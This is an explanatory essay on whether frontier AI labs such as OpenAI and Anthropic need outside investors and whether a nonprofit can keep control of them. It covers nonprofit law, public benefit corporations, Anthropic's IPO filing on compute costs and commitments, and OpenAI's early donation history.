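# Does frontier AI need outside investors, and can a nonprofit stay in control of a lab that takes their money?

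## Why a nonprofit cannot sell shares, and the argument that AI labs must

Frontier AI labs build the most capable general AI models. Much of their spending goes on compute, meaning the chips and running time needed to train models, run experiments and serve users. Two of these labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, say they have a public purpose. OpenAI says it exists to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, says its purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Both have taken money from outside investors, who expect a financial return. Both have also given the power to choose company directors to a body without a profit motive, which is a nonprofit foundation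 at OpenAI and a trust at Anthropic.

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Its leaders came to believe that donors would never pay for the compute, and that the lab therefore had to offer investors a share of the returns. Their belief can be checked partly against the lab's accounts, but whether the people responsible for the mission can stay in charge once investors have paid depends on the law and on bargaining power. Both questions arise from a rule about what a nonprofit may do with its money.

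### The nondistribution constraint

State nonprofit corporation law allows a nonprofit to make a profit but not to pay it out to the people who control the organization. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann called this rule the nondistribution constraint in his 1980 article *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise*, and built the leading economic theory of nonprofits on it. He explains in *The Rationale for Exempting Nonprofit Organizations from Corporate Income Taxation* (1981) that officers, directors and members cannot receive the organization's net earnings, which must all go back into the services it exists to provide.

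Hansmann argues that people prefer to deal with a nonprofit when there is "contract failure", meaning that buyers cannot compare what rival providers offer, or cannot find out afterwards whether they got what they paid for. A profit-seeking firm can then get away with overcharging for poor work. His example is the Red Cross, whose donors are in effect buying disaster relief for strangers. They have no contract with those strangers, and they could hardly specify which blanket their fifty dollars should buy. A for-profit relief company might keep some of the money as profit instead of spending it on relief. Nobody who runs the Red Cross can lawfully do so, which gives donors some assurance without a detailed contract. A donor who pays for AI that benefits humanity is, if anything, less able to check on delivery than a donor who pays for blankets.

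Later scholars doubt that contract failure explains as much as Hansmann thought. Hwang and Lund (2025), in *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, point out that nonprofits or foundations control brewers, furniture makers and candy companies, whose customers can judge the goods for themselves, and that parents can now learn a good deal about colleges from published rankings. They think a shared purpose motivates managers and staff in these organizations and partly replaces the supervision that shareholders provide elsewhere. *The Organization of Social Enterprise* (2026) notes that lenders such as Compartamos and BancoSol have widened access to capital in developing countries as for-profit firms, without the nondistribution constraint. So the constraint may be neither the only reason nonprofits succeed nor necessary for doing good on a large scale. These objections do not affect the other half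 of Hansmann's account, which is about money.

### What a nonprofit can raise

An ordinary company can raise capital by selling equity, meaning ownership shares that carry a claim on its profits or value and, usually, a vote. A nonprofit has no equity to sell because, in Hansmann's formulation, it cannot issue shares that give their holders both a right to net earnings and control. This leaves it with few ways to raise capital.

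- Gifts. Hansmann calls them uncertain and commonly inadequate, because of free riding: where everyone will enjoy the result, each potential donor does better to let others pay. The tax deduction for charitable giving helps, though probably not enough to close the gap.
- Grants from foundations and governments. These follow the grantmaker's own priorities and budget, and usually come for a set purpose and period.
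- Loans. Lenders seldom finance close to the whole of any firm's capital, and Hansmann finds them more cautious still with nonprofits. As debt grows, the borrower's assets no longer cover it. The lender can raise the interest rate to compensate, but a nonprofit with uncertain income will then miss payments, and each missed payment means a costly foreclosure or another renegotiation.
- Retained surplus. A nonprofit can save what it earns from sales and donations, and the savings can also back further borrowing. It needs a surplus first, however, and saving takes time.
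- Income from a subsidiary. A nonprofit can own an ordinary business and collect its profits. Somebody has to fund that business until it makes any, and US law taxes some of this income even when the parent is exempt.

A surplus can also cover a nonprofit's losses in a bad year. In an ordinary company, shareholders absorb those losses. A nonprofit has no such owners, so, as the economist Glenn Hubbard observes, it must find another way to absorb shocks. Hansmann defends the exemption from corporate income tax as compensation for the shortage of capital, because it lets nonprofits keep more of what they earn and so grow faster.

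Nonprofits live mostly on sales rather than charity. In 1976, according to figures that Hansmann cites, US nonprofits got 70% of their revenue from sales and receipts and 15% from contributions, gifts and grants. The nondistribution constraint allows a nonprofit AI lab to charge for its models, but the lab must pay for a model before it can sell access to it. Loans fit badly too, because much of the money goes to rented computing time, which a lender cannot seize. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that AI startups pass the great majority of the money they raise to cloud providers.

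### Who gets the money and who decides

A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, but it can set up a for-profit company that can sell shares to anyone. The nonprofit then has to find a way to sell claims on the company's money without selling control of the company.

The right to receive money from a company (an economic right) is separate from the right to choose its directors or make decisions (a control right), and a company can give these rights to different people in whatever proportions buyers will accept. Suppose a company has 100 ordinary shares, of which a foundation holds 26 and investors hold 74. The foundation also has a special right to appoint all seven directors. If the company pays out $100 million, the foundation receives $26 million and the investors receive $74 million. If the company then raises capital by selling 30 new shares to investors, the foundation's stake falls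 to 26 out of 130, or 20%, but it still appoints all seven directors.

OpenAI's present arrangement looks much like this. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company completed its recapitalization on 28 October 2025, exchanging its investors' limited profit shares for ordinary equity. The OpenAI Foundation then held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace any of them at any time. However, Not For Private Gain's *November Update*, written by critics of the restructuring, describes the nonprofit board's right to hire directors as exclusive but its right to fire them as non-exclusive.

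### Public benefit corporations and charities

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which, despite their name, are for-profit companies with shareholders. Under Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, such a company's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit, and its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. None of the three has priority unless the company's own documents give it priority. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI promised such a priority, saying that its charter and governance would require the mission to guide safety decisions.

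Enforcement is weak. Directors owe no duty to the people the public benefit is meant to serve. A director's balancing decision satisfies the duties owed to stockholders and the company if it is informed, disinterested and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to stockholders, unless its certificate or bylaws require publication. Only stockholders who own at least 2% of the shares, alone or as a group, can sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a listed company, $2 million worth of stock is enough if that is less than 2%.

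OpenAI valued the Foundation's 26% stake at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. At that value, and while the company is unlisted, the 2% threshold means that plaintiffs must together hold $10 billion of stock to sue over its balancing duty. Shareholders with that much stock rarely sue a company for putting too much weight on profit.

A charity has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The attorney general acts for the public and can go to court when directors put charitable assets to other uses. The chapter finds that outside stakeholders in a public benefit corporation, by contrast, have no right to sue, that courts defer heavily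 to its directors, and that there has been very little public litigation over purpose. It also reports that scholars suspect the form is nearly redundant, since courts largely protect the directors of ordinary companies too when they choose to consider interests other than those of shareholders.

A charity's purpose isn't enforced automatically either, because the attorney general has other cases and some discretion. Still, Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California led to safety commitments in 2025, including a nonprofit veto on new model releases. A lab that began as a public benefit corporation has no such charitable assets to protect, and its outside guardians have only the powers that its own documents give them.

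### The argument in premises

OpenAI and its founders have made their case for outside investment in parts, across several documents and years. The full argument is roughly as follows.

1. The mission requires the lab to work at the frontier.
2. Work at the frontier costs more than gifts and loans can supply.
3. Investors could supply the rest, but they pay only for returns.
4. Investors also require some control, or the removal of limits on their returns.

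Therefore the lab must sell equity. People who make this argument often also conclude that the nonprofit must give up some control. Any one of the four premises could be false even if the other three are true.

The argument that AI labs must sell shares assumes that they need to be at the frontier. OpenAI (2019), in the post that announced its first for-profit company, wrote that it would pursue its mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI". A mission to ensure that AGI benefits everyone does not obviously require building it, since an organization might pursue that mission through safety research or policy work on a far smaller budget. In the same post, OpenAI said it was willing to step aside and merge with a "value-aligned" organization, at reduced or zero payout to investors, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritize. The case for building AGI is that it gives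 a lab influence. OpenAI (2024), in *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, credits its own progress with helping to bring about competing products and new work on safety. A critic would call the competing products an arms race, and if the critic is right, the argument for outside investment fails regardless of what compute costs.

Only the claim about cost can be checked against financial accounts. OpenAI's early donors gave $137 million in cash, and in 2019 the lab thought it would have to raise on the order of $10 billion. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that it would probably need more capital than any nonprofit had ever raised. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) compared this with the $4.6 billion that United Way said it raised every year, but warned that the two organizations were not alike. At that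 rate, United Way would raise $10 billion in a little over two years. The 2019 estimate was therefore enormous for a research lab but within the range of organized giving. Nobody has shown, however, that United Way's donors would have paid for supercomputers. By 2024 OpenAI was pointing to the hundreds of billions of dollars that large companies were investing in AI, and donations seem very unlikely to match that.

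Even then, the premise leaves out revenue from customers. In a letter on changing its structure, OpenAI wrote that it could not supply nearly as much AI as people wanted and had to limit their use. Some of the capital therefore goes toward meeting demand, which customers can pay for. A lab that grew only as fast as its revenue allowed would grow more slowly and might fall behind the frontier.

Sutskever made a milder version of the argument, saying that people who give to a nonprofit never see the money again and that it is "quite a bit harder" to persuade them. Some funders fall between donors and investors who seek only returns. Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation was among the first investors in OpenAI's for-profit company, and OpenAI advised investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation. A parent company may fund a lab because it wants the technology, and a state may do so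 for its own reasons. Returns can also be limited. OpenAI's first investors accepted a return capped at a multiple of the sum they invested, and Sutskever likened their stake to a bond, which ends once the company has paid it off.

The fourth premise combines two separate demands. Investors may want an uncapped share of the profits, a say in how the company is run, or both, but only a say in running it threatens the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI argued for change in December 2024, it said that investors, at such a scale of capital, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". This was a complaint about unusual terms from a company that wanted to change them. Its plan went further, giving control of the business to the new public benefit corporation and leaving the nonprofit to run charitable programs. OpenAI gave a separate reason, that the old structure did not let the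 board directly consider the interests of those who financed the mission. It never showed that investors would refuse ordinary shares in a company controlled by a nonprofit.

Investors have agreed to fund a lab that a nonprofit controls. OpenAI said in 2025 that its nonprofit would keep control and hold an equity stake, and that this recapitalization would let the company raise the capital it required. Fortune (2025) reported that the completed deal lifted long-standing restrictions on capital and gave Microsoft a 27% stake, while the nonprofit foundation still controlled the company. The deal removed the limits on investors' returns but did not give them control of the board. Investors have also accepted a minority of board seats elsewhere, as at Anthropic. Under the charter described in the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, a trust would eventually elect three of Anthropic's five directors.

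A lab can therefore sell equity without giving up mission control, the legal power of a body with no profit motive to direct or stop the company for the sake of its purpose. But other pressures can still keep that body from using its power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against shareholders but overlooked what it calls "superstakeholders": employees and big technology suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits and whom the company cannot replace. They don't need votes to put pressure on the company. Employees can threaten to leave and a supplier can offer to hire them, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and a special right to appoint directors doesn't prevent either.

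## What frontier AI costs and how much outside money the labs have used

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its registration statement, the document a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. The filing shows what Anthropic spends, what its customers pay and how much investors have put in. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but the press has reported some of the results it gave its investors. These figures can be used to test the claim that frontier work costs more than gifts and loans can supply.

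### Where the money goes

The final training run, which produces the version of a model that a lab releases, is a small part of the cost of developing it, though people often quote it as the full cost. Epoch AI, which researches the costs of AI, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million of this went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The low training cost that the Chinese lab DeepSeek published for one of its models also covered only a final run, not the research behind it. A lab that wants to reach a result first has to pay for failed experiments too, while a competitor that learns from the frontier what works could, as Epoch points out, copy the result for a fraction of the original cost.

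The standard history of training costs is *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), by Cottier and co-authors at Epoch AI and Stanford University. Their main method estimates a model's cost from the wear on the chips during its training, plus the energy. With staff included, hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a model, research staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%, according to Epoch AI's summary. They expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. The paper also cites a faster forecast from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024, and up to $10 billion within two years.

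Epoch's later estimates are lower. Poleg charts them up to July 2026 in *The price of the frontier* and finds that the cost of the most expensive run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about doubled every year, to hundreds of millions of dollars. Amodei may have meant a different quantity, since a lab that buys a cluster of chips pays the full price at the start, while Epoch counts only part of that price toward a run, based on how much of the chips' working life it uses. Poleg also warns that the estimates are very uncertain.

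Total spending on compute has grown faster than the cost of the largest training run. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the growth in spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. It puts Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026 at nearly $10 billion. If these rates continue, final training runs will make up a shrinking share of a frontier lab's spending.

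The table uses Anthropic's filing to break down its spending by use. It follows Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimated the last two rows because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose the split.

| Anthropic, billions of dollars | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
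| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |

In the first half of 2026, 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier, serving customers cost Anthropic 88 cents of each dollar they paid. By 2026 it cost 15 cents, and Anthropic kept 66 cents after partner fees and marketing. The surplus went into building the next models.

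Anthropic's other costs are harder to separate. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million, so its operating costs were about $17 billion, and compute made up a little over half of that. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports $3.2 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships, mostly fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. This leaves roughly $5 billion for everything else, including researchers' pay. Staff are therefore a substantial cost, but probably a smaller share of the total than for the older models that Cottier and co-authors studied.

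Labs also sign contracts for compute that they will receive years later. These contracts are now far larger than any amount in the table, and they are much of the reason estimates of what a lab "needs" differ widely.

### How OpenAI's estimates grew

Later figures were much larger than OpenAI's 2019 estimate of about $10 billion. In November 2025, Futurism's *The Amount of Money OpenAI Lost Last Quarter* reported that the company had agreed to buy $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over five years. A month later, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's* put OpenAI's cloud commitments at $1.4 trillion and reported that the company forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028, about three-quarters of that year's projected revenue.

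The $10 billion was money to raise, while the $1.4 trillion is the price of compute to buy, so the two figures are not one estimate that rose 140-fold in six years. OpenAI expects customers to pay for much of that compute, since Altman was predicting revenue of hundreds of billions by 2030. The forecast loss is a closer measure of the capital needed, because somebody other than customers has to cover it.

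OpenAI has so far continued to lose money. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose by roughly half to $10 billion, while its operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which is based on documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned, though its margin improved from minus 150% to minus 109%.

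### How much outside capital Anthropic used

A lab's need for outside capital is the largest gap that ever opens between what it has spent so far and what its customers have paid it so far. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion, $5 billion and $12 billion in three successive years, and its customers pay nothing, $1 billion and $14 billion. The running gap is $2 billion after the first year, $6 billion after the second and $4 billion after the third. The lab spent $19 billion in total, but it needed only $6 billion from someone other than its customers. If S is spending and R is customers' payments in each period, the need is the maximum, over all dates T, of:

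(S₁ − R₁) + (S₂ − R₂) + … + (S_T − R_T)

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026. It still held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to its filing, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. In the five years since its founding, it had therefore used up $9.4 billion, less than 7% of what investors had given it.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow in the first half of 2026 at plus $3.9 billion, which implies that the gap was wider at the end of 2025, at about $13.3 billion. Anthropic made an operating loss in the first quarter of 2026 and a profit in the second, so the gap may have peaked slightly higher a few months into the year.

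Financial Express lists the operating losses as $2.98 billion in 2024, $8.06 billion in 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026, or $11.7 billion in total. This is a rough check, but the total is close enough to the cash figures to suggest that they aren't just a result of timing.

The filing also shows a much larger figure, a net loss of $80.7 billion in six months. Of this, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge on convertible notes (loans that investors can swap for shares) and similar instruments. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the notes become more valuable, and accounting rules count the increase as a loss to Anthropic. The charge involved no cash leaving the company, so it doesn't count toward the capital Anthropic used.

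The need for outside money is somewhat larger than the cash figures imply, for two reasons. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that Anthropic earned more than $1 billion in interest on its cash in the first half of 2026. That interest came from holding investors' money, so a lab without the money would have had to find another billion dollars. Anthropic also pays its staff partly in stock and options, which cost it no cash. A nonprofit has no stock to give, so it would have to pay higher wages or persuade people to work for less.

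Even with a few billion dollars added, the need looks small next to the hundreds of billions in the compute contracts. It is close to the $10 billion that OpenAI expected to raise in 2019. It is also about a hundred times the $137 million in cash that OpenAI's early donors gave, so past AI philanthropy provides no evidence that donors would have covered it. But unlike the compute contracts, it is within the range of the largest charitable fundraising.

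### Whether revenue could have paid for it

Anthropic earned $21.3 billion in revenue from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. If that revenue roughly matched the cash it received, customers had covered about two-thirds of all its spending to that point. This supports the idea that a frontier lab can fund itself largely from sales, as most nonprofits do, and needs outside money only to get started.

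However, three-quarters of that revenue arrived in the last six months. In 2024 Anthropic earned $386 million and spent nearly nine times as much. It also had to order compute long before it could sell the results. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic credits its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. On that schedule, it would have ordered the capacity behind its $16.3 billion of revenue in early 2026 between mid-2024 and mid-2025, when its revenue was a small fraction of that. A lab that could spend only what customers had already paid would have ordered much less compute, trained weaker models and probably earned less in 2026.

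The running total shows how much Anthropic ended up using, but nobody knew that amount in advance. Amodei said on a podcast in early 2026 that a lab goes bankrupt if it buys compute for tenfold growth and gets fivefold growth. If Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 had been half of what it was, with the same costs, the lab would have needed another $8 billion within six months. Some costs would have fallen along with sales, but most of the compute was already on order. A careful lab therefore has to raise enough to survive a bad outcome, even though some of that money will go unspent if all goes well.

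Recent fundraising explains some of Anthropic's large balance. The company announced a $65 billion funding round on 28 May 2026, according to its press release as published by GIC (2026), one of its investors. If all the money had arrived by the end of June, Anthropic had raised nearly half of its total funding to date only about a month before the balance was counted. The lab had not yet needed the unspent cash, but it might need it later.

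### What the cash has to back

Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, substantially all for compute and infrastructure, in an amended filing of 2 November 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Earlier counts added up the contracts named in the first version of the filing and came to around $800 billion. The cash and investments Anthropic held in June would pay for about 15% of the $895.4 billion.

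Anthropic can pay this over many years and won't necessarily owe all of it. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that the earlier $807 billion tally mixed firm commitments with potential spending on different terms, and some payments fall as late as 2045. The largest cancellable contract, for up to $120.5 billion, is with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and either side can end it at 90 days' notice from early 2027. But most of the other contracts are hard to get out of. Anthropic must pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 whether or not it uses the capacity, and it has leased chips from Broadcom for another $161.2 billion. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout* reported in September that about 80% of an earlier, smaller total was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

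Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered. In October 2026 Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering* (2026). That rate would have to rise by more than a quarter just to pay those five suppliers, before covering staff, cloud companies' fees and other expenses. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

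It is unclear whether it will. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 140% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47% in the third, when the company returned to an operating loss of $567 million. At 47% a quarter, revenue would still grow nearly fivefold in a year. That is very fast, but it is close to the rate that Amodei said would ruin a lab that had bought compute for tenfold growth. The outcome depends largely on how much growth Anthropic assumed when it signed its compute contracts.

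These commitments do not by themselves create a need for outside capital. If revenue rises at least as fast as the payments fall due, customers' money covers them all, and the running total never passes its old peak of about $13 billion. Investors' cash is a reserve in case revenue falls short. It probably also helps get the contracts signed, because a supplier that builds data centers for one customer wants to know that the customer can pay in a bad year. Anthropic added to this reserve in November 2026 by listing on the stock market. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares. Nearly $2 billion of that went to the founders, who sold some of their own shares. With the rest and the June balance, Anthropic could cover roughly a quarter of its commitments.

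The small net use of outside money is therefore good evidence of what the frontier cost in the past, but weak evidence of how much funding a lab could safely have gone without. A nonprofit lab might have matched Anthropic's spending up to 2025 with about $13 billion in gifts. To sign the same contracts, it would also have needed to ask donors for a reserve many times larger, in the hope of never spending it.

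### Why OpenAI's bill looks so different

Anthropic is a single, very successful case. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters of 2026 alone total $21 billion, more money than Anthropic had used in its whole existence. An operating loss isn't the same as cash spent, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

The usual press comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. The Tribune's *OpenAI continues to report heavy losses as revenue rises* specifies that the $10.9 billion is an adjusted loss, which leaves out certain items, whereas Anthropic's $567 million is unadjusted. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gives Anthropic an adjusted margin of plus 11% for the same quarter. The contrast with OpenAI's minus 109% is starker, although the two companies may not adjust for the same things.

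The two labs differed less in spending than in what customers paid them. In the third quarter, Anthropic's operating costs were about $17.5 billion and OpenAI's, on its adjusted figures, about $20.9 billion, while customers paid Anthropic $17 billion and OpenAI $10 billion. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay for what they use. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, according to Futurism, and the vast majority paid nothing. Some of OpenAI's loss presumably comes from serving those people, and a lab with a different product could avoid it. But giving the product away to hundreds of millions of people is arguably closer to a mission of benefiting everyone than selling code to large firms.

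Two frontier labs that spend similar sums can need very different amounts of outside money, and neither could have known in 2021 which of them would need more. Investors deal with this uncertainty by backing several labs and expecting gains on the successful ones to cover losses on the rest. If a foundation funded five labs and four failed, it would bear the cost of those failures, and the fifth lab's success would not refill its endowment because donations earn no return.

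Anthropic's revenue could also fall. Five customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers can cut their spending at any time. An AI lab's sales depend on how its latest model compares with its rivals', which makes fifteen-year contracts risky.

### Suppliers as investors

Much of the labs' outside money has come from companies that sell them compute. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on renting that company's computers. The cloud company gets the $10 billion back as sales and keeps its shares. If running the computers costs it $6 billion, it has in effect paid $6 billion for shares that would have cost an ordinary investor $10 billion. Suppliers therefore have a reason to invest that other investors lack, and the announced sum overstates what they put at risk.

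Hindustan Times, drawing on Bloomberg's reading of the filing, reports that Amazon had invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $15 billion more, subject to conditions. Google had invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, tied to performance targets. If both pay in full, their investment will total about $76 billion. Anthropic must pay them at least $224.5 billion for computing. Critics call such arrangements circular, and some of the money does return to the companies that invested it, but about two-thirds of what Anthropic owes them will have to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

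Chip companies make similar deals. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply it with computing capacity that Anthropic expects to cost more than $20 billion. Nvidia, whose chips Anthropic rents through several other companies, bought shares in the private sale of November 2026, as did Google and Microsoft. Microsoft has been the main company to both supply OpenAI and invest in it. Because of its stake, Microsoft must record a share of OpenAI's losses in its own accounts. In the third quarter of 2025, that share reduced Microsoft's profit by $3.1 billion, from which The Register inferred that OpenAI had lost about $11.5 billion that quarter.

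Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell Claude to their cloud customers and keep a fee. These sales made up 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and 48% in the first half of 2026. All three companies also build or sell competing models, and Anthropic warns investors that these overlapping roles could create conflicts of interest. Google and Amazon hold shares without votes, so their influence comes from Anthropic's dependence on them for chips and sales. They would have that influence even if they had never invested.

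### Borrowing against chips

Banks and chip companies have found a partial way to lend against computing capacity that a lab only rents. Investors set up a separate company, which borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, that company still owns the chips. Broadcom, which also supplies chips to Anthropic, promises to back the debt. Hindustan Times reports that the first of these deals raised $35 billion and that Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, on the day Anthropic published its accounts.

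This arrangement doesn't require the lab to have shareholders, so a nonprofit could in principle use it. But chips lose value quickly, and a guarantor like Broadcom has to believe that the lab will keep paying rent for years. Anthropic could point to fast-growing revenue and more than $130 billion in reserves raised from investors. The lab's direct borrowing depends even more clearly on equity. It can draw up to $77 billion in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google. Lenders accept such notes because they can convert them into shares, which a nonprofit doesn't have. Anthropic also has an ordinary bank credit line, but only for $15 billion.

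Debt of this kind passes some of the risk to other companies without removing it. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips, and that if they can't get it, the computing capacity may arrive late, cost more or never arrive.

### Companies that pay from their own profits

Google and Meta build frontier models without selling shares in a separate lab. They can pay for compute with cash from their other businesses, chiefly advertising, so a bad year for their AI products would not by itself leave them unable to pay. According to Understanding AI, Google and Berkshire Hathaway were the only non-bank companies with larger cash reserves than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Google built up its reserves from decades of sales, whereas Anthropic raised nearly all of its cash from investors within five years.

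A company that pays for AI from its operating cash may still need outside finance. Meta, for example, was seeking to raise as much as $95 billion in October 2026. Such a company also still answers to its shareholders, who own the profits it spends. When Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company would spend up to $72 billion on AI that year, its stock fell by 11%.

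## OpenAI on donations, 2015 to 2018, and the lawsuit over its purpose

OpenAI's founders concluded in 2017 that donations would not pay for AGI. The lab spent less than $29 million that year, and its donors gave more than it spent. The founders were relying on a forecast of compute costs, which donors had not yet refused to cover. Their emails and notes from the time are public largely because Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest early donor, sued OpenAI in 2024 over its move toward profit. OpenAI published many of them in its defense, so the selection probably favors OpenAI.

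### What donors promised and what they gave

Altman and Greg Brockman, a co-founder who became chief technology officer, at first planned to raise $100 million. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) quotes an email in which Musk urged them to announce a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested $1 billion and promised to "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide".

OpenAI received about 13% of the $1 billion pledged at its launch. *Elon Musk used to say he put $100M in* (2023) uses federal tax filings to put total donations through 2021 at $133.2 million, slightly less than OpenAI's figure of $137 million. YC Research, one of the donors named at the launch, gave nothing.

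OpenAI said Musk gave less than $45 million, while coverage of the trial, such as the Associated Press's (2026), put the figure at $38 million. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $10 million a year for three years (*OpenAI general support*, 2017). Altman gave $3.8 million by forgiving a loan he had made to the lab. Techyes' *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* lists the major donors of 2018 as the foundations of Reid Hoffman and Dustin Moskowitz, Fidelity Charitable, the games executive Gabe Newell, Amazon Web Services, and Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, Alameda Research.

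The table compares gifts with costs. The yearly totals come from ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, and most of the detail from Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, which reproduces the tax returns. The 2017 cloud computing figure comes from EncycloReader, a copy of Wikipedia.

| OpenAI, millions of dollars | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts received | 13.8 | 33.2 | 49.9 |
| Total spending | 11.2 | 28.7 | 51.5 |
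| Pay and benefits | 7.1 | 15.8 | 15.4 |
| Cloud computing | 2.3 | 7.9 | 30.6 |

Cloud computing rose from a fifth of the lab's spending to about 60% in two years. It accounted for almost all of the increase in costs between 2017 and 2018, when spending on staff fell slightly.

Gifts seem to have kept pace because the 2018 figure includes $20 million that a donor had pledged the year before. Counted by pledge date, giving fell from about $53 million in 2017 to $30 million in 2018, just as the cost of compute rose sharply. Musk had suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman testified that this left OpenAI with "an extremely short runway of cash". Still, in December 2018 Altman told Musk that the lab should have enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. OpenAI ended that month with $18.9 million in cash, enough for four to five months at the 2018 rate of spending,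 so Altman was presumably counting on money that had not yet arrived.

### Why the estimate of compute changed

In early 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that massive clusters were worth having but played "a less important role" than ideas. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) includes emails showing that he had changed his mind by June 2017. Previously, having more chips let a lab run more experiments at once but did not make a single large experiment any faster, so a university lab could still compete with Google. Researchers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which let them run an experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. Sutskever estimated that the smallest competitive cluster had grown 10 to 100 times larger.

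OpenAI saw the same thing in its work on the video game Dota 2. Each experiment on the one-against-one version already used more than 1,000 processor cores, and Sutskever expected the five-against-five version to need experiments at least ten times larger. In July he wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers who wait longer find it hard to keep the problem in their heads. If he was right, the speed of a lab's hardware limits what it can discover. OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used for training, and he estimated that Google's research group, Google Brain, had around 100,000.

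OpenAI's immediate costs were still small. Sutskever wanted 5,000 GPUs, which he thought would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. He expected hardware spending to grow exponentially after that, but believed AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". In November 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes that OpenAI needed "upper bound, $150M for 2018", and that more money would not make it move faster at that point. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which reprints the notes, adds that the founders told Musk they would eventually have to raise $10 billion.

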